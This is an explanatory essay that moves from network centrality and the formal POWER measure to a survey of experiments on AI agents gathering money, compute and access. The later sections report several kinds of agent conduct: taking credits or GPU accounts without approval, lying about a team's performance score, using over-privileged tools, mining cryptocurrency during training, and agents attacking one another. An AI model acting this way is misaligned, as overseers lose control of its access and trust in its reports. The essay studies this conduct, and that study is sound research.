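The centre is the most central position by every usual measure. Its betweenness is 4/6, compared with 3/6 for each inner position and 0 for each outer one. But the inner positions earned the most. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reports that an inner person got, on average, 13.97 of the 24 points in a deal with the centre, leaving the centre about 10, and 15.43 in a deal with an outer person, leaving the outer person about 8.6.

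Cook and colleagues also simulated this network and three larger ones, with 7, 10 and 13 people. In all four, the inner positions got more than half of the points. In the largest, they got up to 20 out of 24 points in deals with outer positions.

The five people on this chain can make at most two deals in a round, so someone is always left out. There are three ways to make two deals, and both inner people trade in all three. The person left out is either the centre or one of the outer people, so these three have to compete to trade with the inner people.

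The result of the deletion test depends on what flows through the network. Removing the centre of the chain stops messages from passing between the two halves, so the centre is a bottleneck for messages. It is not a bottleneck for trade, because the remaining four people can still make two deals. Only one deal is possible if one of the centre's neighbours leaves instead.

### A measure that can count strong partners against you

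Bonacich proposed a measure that covers both cases. Each person's score depends on their partners' scores:

cᵢ = Σⱼ (α + βcⱼ)

The sum is over i's partners. α only sets the scale, so we can let it be 1. If β is positive, partners with higher scores add more to i's score. If β is negative, they add less, because someone with good alternatives is harder to bargain with. If β is 0, the measure just counts partners.

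On the five-person chain, the scores satisfy three equations:

- centre = 2 × (1 + β × inner)
- inner = (1 + β × centre) + (1 + β × outer)
- outer = 1 + β × inner

Solving them for three values of β gives:

| β | Centre | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.92 | 6.15 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

The centre and the inner people have two partners each, but at β = −0.4 the centre scores only half as much as an inner person. This is because both of the centre's partners are strong, whereas each inner person has an outer partner who has no other partner. The measure also puts the centre above the outer positions, which fits the experiment, although Cook and colleagues had expected the centre and outer positions to be equally weak.

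Bonacich's measure fits less well in the seven-person network, where a centre has three inner partners, each with one outer partner. It ranks the centre first whatever the value of β, although the inner positions again earned more. Bonacich got the right order only by letting the outer positions add to their partners' scores but not the reverse, which he called ad hoc. Users must also choose β, and Rodan, in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, finds little guidance in the literature on how. The measure is therefore better at explaining why a central bargainer can be weak than at predicting how much anyone will earn.

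A positive β suits a chain of command. Suppose a president gives orders to one manager, who gives orders to two clerks. If the manager passes on each of the president's orders to each clerk with probability β, the president reaches 1 + 2β people on average, while the manager reaches two. The president therefore has more influence than the manager if β is above 0.5, and less if β is below 0.5, when the manager usually doesn't pass orders on.

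The Medici benefited from both effects. They could pass messages between groups that did not talk to each other, and most of their supporters had few alternatives. The oligarchs' allies were better connected and could more easily turn to someone else.

### Offices and permits as gates

An institution can give someone access that their personal ties don't provide. An office, a licence or an official's signature opens a region of states, such as practising medicine or signing contracts for a city, that an agent can't enter without it. The traveller's fare similarly gave access to the airport, but nobody could take the flight back afterwards, whereas an official who grants a permit can usually cancel it.

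Suppose the traveller can always live in the village, and a residence permit adds the three cities. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore travel time and let the four places have independent, uniform rewards. A permanent permit gives the traveller POWER 4/5, compared with 1/2 without one, a gain of 0.3. Now suppose that at each step officials cancel the permit with probability q, for good, and send the traveller back to the village. The gain is then multiplied by

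(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

If q is 1%, POWER with the permit is 0.78 at γ = 0.9, 0.65 at γ = 0.99 and 0.53 at γ = 0.999. A very patient traveller gets almost nothing from the permit, because nearly all of the future they care about comes after it is cancelled. Freezing a bank account for a month, by contrast, hurts impatient agents most.

If the traveller can apply again, revocation matters less. Suppose a new application has a 4% chance of succeeding at each step. In the long run, the traveller has a permit 80% of the time, and for a very patient traveller POWER is 0.74 with or without a permit today. The gate is then like a two-way doorway, and having a permit now is only a temporary advantage.

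Officials seldom cancel permits at random. If they would cancel the permit of anyone who moved to Cairo, the permit opens only Lisbon and Oslo, and the traveller's POWER falls from 4/5 to 3/4 even if officials never cancel a permit. A map of what the permit allows on paper would therefore overstate the traveller's options. If the officials' reaction depends on what the traveller did last year, each state in the map has to record what the traveller did, or the map loses the Markov property.

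The number of officials who must approve a request also matters. Suppose two officials each independently refuse one request in ten. If either signature is enough, a request succeeds 99% of the time, and neither official is a bottleneck. If both signatures are required, it succeeds 81% of the time, and each official is a bottleneck, so anyone who wants something the officials control has a reason to win over both, whatever they want it for.

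Florence strictly limited formal access to power. Members of its governing council served two-month terms, and a law of 1293 barred certain old noble families from high office. Cosimo de' Medici held the city's highest office for only three two-month terms. But after 1434, foreign princes went to his private palace to settle international affairs, which annoyed the officials they bypassed. His influence substituted for the office, so the office was no longer a bottleneck for the princes. His earlier exile had kept him out of the city but had not broken up his party, which he continued to direct by secret messages.

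### POWER when other agents respond

An official who cancels permits with a fixed probability is part of the map's rules, like a risk of bad weather. But real officials may change their behaviour when the traveller changes plans. In that case, we can't say how well the traveller could do from a given state without also saying what the officials will do.

Turner and Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games by holding the other players' strategies fixed. A player's POWER is then the best payoff they could get against those strategies, averaged over the goals they might have.

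For example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin. One player gets 1 if the sides match, and the other gets 1 if they differ. Each has only one possible goal, so POWER doesn't require averaging over goals. If both choose heads or tails at random, neither can get more than 1/2 on average, and their POWER adds up to 1. If the first player always shows heads while the second still chooses at random, the second could win every time by showing tails. The second player's POWER is then 1 and the first player's is still 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

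The total payoff in this game is always 1, but total POWER can be higher. Each player's best possible payoff is at least as high as their actual one, so total POWER is at least 1. It equals 1 only if both players are doing the best they can against each other. Power therefore becomes scarcer in a contest like this as the players improve.

When both sides optimise, a game may also have several sets of strategies in which each player responds optimally to the others. POWER can differ between these sets, and the rules of the game don't determine which one will occur.

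### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022) avoid this difficulty in *Instrumental convergence* by letting the agents learn in turn. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions, while the AI agent moves at random. They then freeze the human agent's policies, because they assume the AI system learns much faster, and let the AI agent learn the best response to each. They calculate each agent's POWER by averaging over many pairs of reward functions.

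The maze has 31 cells, and either agent can be in any of them, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. The agents' goals are independent, meaning that one agent's rewards carry no information about the other's. At γ = 0.1, with the human agent in one particular cell, its POWER is 0.680 when the AI agent is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent is at a junction, where the AI agent has more moves to choose from.

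Across all joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo call this *instrumental misalignment*.

They then banned the agents from occupying the same cell, which leaves 930 states and lets one agent block the other. The table compares the correlations.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
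|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they stand next to each other and so both do better apart. Blocking increased conflict between far-sighted agents, and the AI agent had its highest POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo saw signs of this advantage appear quite suddenly as they raised γ above about 0.9.

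The agents were in conflict even when they could walk through each other because Harris and Suo give each joint state its own reward, so each agent cares where the other is as well as where it is itself. If each cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other in the version without blocking, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The conflict in that version therefore comes from an assumption about goals, much as the value of Ofer's log did. The advantage of blocking depends less on such an assumption, since an agent stuck in a dead end loses access to the rest of the maze whatever it wants from it.

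The results also describe an extreme case in which only one side adapts, because the human agent's policies are frozen and it never learns to avoid the corridor or to negotiate.

On a 3 × 3 grid, Harris and Suo found a correlation of about −0.5 when the two agents had independent goals and 1 when they had the same goals. With the same goals, the human agent had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI agent was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI agent could make better use of the centre and anything it achieved also benefited the human agent. When Harris and Suo mixed the two cases, the conflict disappeared on average once the agents' goals were identical about 20% of the time and independent otherwise.

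### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Whether power is rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have more only if another has less, depends on what the agents want and how they respond to each other. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers best, but they are so deferential that if anyone asked for something else, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore get any pizza they choose, which is absolute power in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has it at the others' expense.

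They all have this power only as long as they don't all try to use it. If one friend insisted on olives and another on no olives, at least one would fail. POWER in games has the same feature, because it measures what each player could get if the others kept to their current strategies. Adding up everyone's POWER can therefore count the same decision several times.

Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, since one agent can be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. The size of the conflict depends on how different their goals are. Suppose one of two people must choose among four options that affect them both, and each person's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If their rewards are independent, the person who chooses gets 4/5 on average and the other gets 1/2, so whoever takes over the decision gains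 0.3 and the other loses 0.3. If their goals are exactly opposed, so that one person's reward is always 1 minus the other's, the gain and the loss are both 0.6. If their goals are identical, it doesn't matter who chooses.

The arithmetic applies when there is a single decision. If the two people can choose separately, each can have 4/5, even if they disagree about everything. For example, two travellers with different favourite cities can both fly unless only one seat is left. More seats would reduce the conflict without changing what either traveller wants.

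Even when agents share goals, it is also unsafe to give one of them all the decisions, because that agent may fail. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that a team of AI agents trained only to maximise a shared reward can come to depend on a single member, whose failure or hostility would then ruin the result for everyone. They propose penalising concentrated power during training. A team with a spare route around each member is harder for one agent to wreck, and each agent has less influence over the rest.

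## Tests of whether AI agents gather money, compute and access

Most results about hubs concern agents that have already found their best policy. Garrett Baker ran a quick notebook experiment on what agents do before they find it. Baker generated random maps on which a few states have very many exits and most have few, assuming that positions such as great wealth are rare and unusually well connected.

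Baker used policy iteration, which starts with an arbitrary policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. During this process, Baker tracked the correlation between a state's value and its number of exits. In a plot of five runs, the correlation was often higher partway through than under the final, optimal policy. This is likely because a state with many exits probably has a good one among them, so early improvements help such states most. Later improvements also find good routes from states with few exits.

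Five runs on toy maps are weak evidence, and Baker expected the effect to depend on the map. The effect could disappear if hubs are hard to reach, or if rewards are so common that the agent finds one without going through a hub.

The states on Baker's maps have no names, so only their connections can affect what an agent does. Language models are harder to interpret. Suppose an agent built on one moves credits into its own account during a task that doesn't need them. Someone may have told it to build up funds. It may be copying the human attitudes to money in its training text. Or it may be responding to what the credits would let it do next, whatever they are called. Only this last possibility bears on the hub explanation.

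### Text games and written scenarios

Alexander Pan and colleagues released an early test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in 2023. An agent plays text stories by choosing actions from a menu, and earns rewards for achieving goals. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark scores actions for four kinds of power: physical energy, money, influence over other characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power score is the total of these scores over a game, averaged over several plays.

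According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 showed a similar trade-off. But a story can reward an agent directly for taking power, and it mentions money explicitly, so a high power score is consistent with all three explanations.

In 2025, He and colleagues released InstrumentalEval, which has 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another model judges whether each answer shows this kind of reasoning. Hacking can bring access, but none of the six categories is specifically about gathering money or compute.

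*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical paper, notes that experimenters often measure power-seeking as escaping human control or beating people by illegitimate means. In one of its examples, agents playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board in their own favour. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot would instead have sought more computers.

Instructions have a large effect on InstrumentalEval scores. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short endings to every scenario and left the rest, including any power available to the model, unchanged. One ending encouraged the model to protect its ability to act and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time with the first ending and 2.8%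 with the second.

Training can also raise or lower the scores. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model. It gave instrumental answers to 25.0% of the scenarios after learning from examples and 38.2% after further training on preferences. The rate then peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. The peak is uncertain because the two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end.

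The fall is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always increases instrumental behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the hub account, because this kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and gathering power would probably not have helped with those.

### Credits, GPUs and budgets

Tests in which agents act give better evidence than written answers. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks on simulated computers. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The agent can scale the service and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without finance's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a GPU job before a deadline and could use a higher-quota account that nobody assigned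 to it. A program checked what each agent had done, so the main results don't depend on the reasons the agents gave.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in about 17% of their runs. Three tasks, including the budget task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four, including the GPU task, had 13 cases in 960 runs, so agents rarely took extra compute.

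Each task came in eight versions. When the rules banned the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs if the approved route worked and in 37 of 210 if it didn't. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in under 1% if it didn't.

That last comparison is the most useful for the hub account, because the credits and accounts kept their names when they lost their use. If the names alone had attracted the agents, the rate should have stayed about the same. But the credits solved only one budget problem, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't vary how many other uses they had. The agents also showed little sign of stockpiling. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records supported the reading that an agent took a shortcut to complete the task, it had tried the approved route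 first.

A forum post, *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, describes a test with larger sums. GPT-5, instructed to put US interests first, played the strategy lead of a team competing with another for budget. The team's true performance score was 71.3%, and GPT-5 could infer that the budget decision would favor its team only if it reported at least 90%. It lied in about 64% of responses when lying could prevent a $3 million loss and in about 20% when lying could gain $3 million. It never lied when the budget was going to stay the same or when nothing suggested that its report would affect the decision.

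GPT-5 therefore seems to have lied for the money, but the money's position on the map doesn't fully explain how often it lied. In two versions of the test, lying left the team with $4 million and honesty left it with $3 million. GPT-5 lied 26% of the time when the team had $4 million and faced a cut, and 2% of the time when the team had $3 million and could get an increase.

People also tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, so GPT-5 may have learned this attitude from human text. It may also treat a defensive lie as less wrong. Another possibility is that the two positions differ, since a team that already has $4 million may have promised to spend it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not show the effect, but their results are weak evidence because they often seemed to recognise the scenario as a test.

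### More access than the task needs

An agent with administrator rights can usually do everything an ordinary user can and more. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use such rights when they don't need them. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary permissions and three have more than the task requires. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the personnel system or by writing directly to the database.

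Six of eleven models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios while an ordinary one remained untried. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

Temporary tool failures explain much of this behaviour. In the main version of the test, each ordinary tool returns an error the first time the agent tries it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for three small models without these errors. Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily powerful tools fell from 56.6% of scenarios to 8.1%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell from 63.4% to 6.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 12.9%.

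Parkinson and colleagues then added a note to each tool stating how much privilege it carried. Seven of the eight models they tested became less likely to choose a powerful tool too early, by up to 19.3 percentage points, although an agent that wanted access for its own sake could have used the notes to find it. Notes about response times had no such effect. But much of the improvement was only a delay. Several models tried every ordinary tool once, got an error each time, and then used a powerful tool.

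These scenarios can reveal careless choices, but they can't show whether agents collect access for later use. Each scenario contains a single task, and the powerful tools complete it no better than the ordinary ones. Testing the hub account would require a series of tasks in which access gained during one opened options in the next.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

One case of an agent taking compute comes from a training run rather than a test. *Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, a language model trained to write software and use tools. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts by the training servers to reach internal networks, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

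The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across several runs and coincided with the agent calling tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the network activity. They report that GPU capacity meant for training was used for mining, that no prompt included instructions to mine, and that no task required it.

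They call these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but their account gives little evidence that the mining was instrumental. It includes no count of mining episodes and no evidence that mining increased the agent's reward or that the agent had any use for the coins. The absence of a prompt suggests that nobody told the agent to mine. But the agent may have reproduced a pattern from its training text, since people often write online about hijacked servers that mine coins. The report doesn't show whether the agent did this or mined the coins for what they could buy.

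Other incidents suggest that an agent can end up with something valuable without seeking it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. Of 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live database.

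One of the rebuilt incidents involved an OpenAI agent that had entered Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In the rebuilt version, agents based on five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and never did so in 30 control runs. An agent may gain this kind of access as a by-product of finishing its task, without seeking anything else the access makes available.

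### Separating the name from the position

An experimenter could test whether agents respond to names or to positions by separating the two. Suppose an agent has to run one of ten errands and must first choose between two kinds of voucher. Vouchers called money pay for only one of the errands, and vouchers called blue slips pay for the other nine. The experimenter assigns each errand in turn, tells the agent which one it has, and records its choice, then swaps the names and repeats the test.

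| What the agent follows | Money pays for one errand, slips for nine | Money pays for nine errands, slips for one |
|---|---|---|
| The name "money" | Money 10 times | Money 10 times |
| An instruction to collect slips | Slips 10 times | Slips 10 times |
| What its errand needs | Slips 9 times, money once | Money 9 times, slips once |
| The number of exits alone | Slips 10 times | Money 10 times |

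The theorems about optimal agents predict the third row. For most goals, the agent chooses the voucher with more uses, but it chooses the other voucher for the one errand that needs it. An agent that chose the voucher with more uses even for that errand would be treating options as valuable in themselves.

Both vouchers need names the agent can easily handle. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) replaced every name in a set of planning problems with a random string. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original problems and none of the renamed ones. An agent that ignored a hub called "xq7" might have done so because it didn't understand the map. The experimenter could check by first asking the agent which errands each voucher pays for.

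Several experiments cover parts of this test, but none varies both the name and the exits of the same resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) changed the names of roles. In one of its games, a "king" and several "peasants" draw on a shared resource, and the king moves last, with no limit on what it can take. The experimenters replaced these titles with neutral ones such as "Agent D" and kept the rules the same. GPT-4o-mini still took nearly everything in the king's role, and the resource collapsed within about a round in all five runs. GPT-4o still took about 30% and kept the resource going for all 12 rounds.

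The titles therefore had little effect, although a modest one could easily go undetected in five runs. Position alone doesn't explain the results either, since the two models behaved in opposite ways in the same position.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) changed the names of political roles and the rules for energy in a small society of agents. Agents still competed for entry to the roles when these had neutral names. Energy transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1 when energy became merely symbolic. The drop suggests that agents noticed whether energy did anything, but transfers measure giving energy away as well as getting it.

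Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a grid where every step uses energy and agents that run out die. The agents gathered energy without being told to survive, and GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. Energy is a bottleneck on this grid because an agent needs it to do anything else.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with little energy and no more to find. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials with the standard prompt, but in only 16.7% with a prompt that presented the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with either prompt. These percentages could come from as few as six trials per condition, but GPT-4o's large drop suggests that some agents respond to the prompt's wording as well as to the map.

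*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) came closer to measuring the effect of exits. It used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. The element "human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads to one. Pan, Xie and Wilson estimated from the players' choices how much weight each player gave to an element's potential to unlock others.

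GPT-4o and two Llama models gave exits almost no weight, much less than human players did. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave them more weight than people did, and discovered 177 elements in 500 attempts, compared with 42 for people and 35 for GPT-4o. But the aim of the game is to discover new elements, so exits are part of the goal. The elements also kept their familiar names, so a model could guess that "human" would be useful.

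*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for a similar pattern in models' stated preferences. It described 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two final states, and compared models' preferences among the states with the probabilities of moving between them. Some models' preferences fitted a value function, meaning the models rated a starting state roughly by the final states it was likely to lead to. These stated preferences show that a model can value a state as a means, but not that it will act to reach that state.

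Coins and tokens resemble money more closely. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let models earn coins by entering rooms that contained letters. In the most extreme cases, models went in and out of rooms to collect coins without reading any letters. A version in which the coins buy nothing would help show whether the word "coin" alone was enough to attract the models.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) sets up gambles that pay in abstract tokens, partly to reduce the influence of what models have learned about money. The tokens can't be exchanged for anything, so the design also removes the options that money gives its holder. Letting an agent spend the tokens on a varying number of errands would restore those options while keeping the neutral name.
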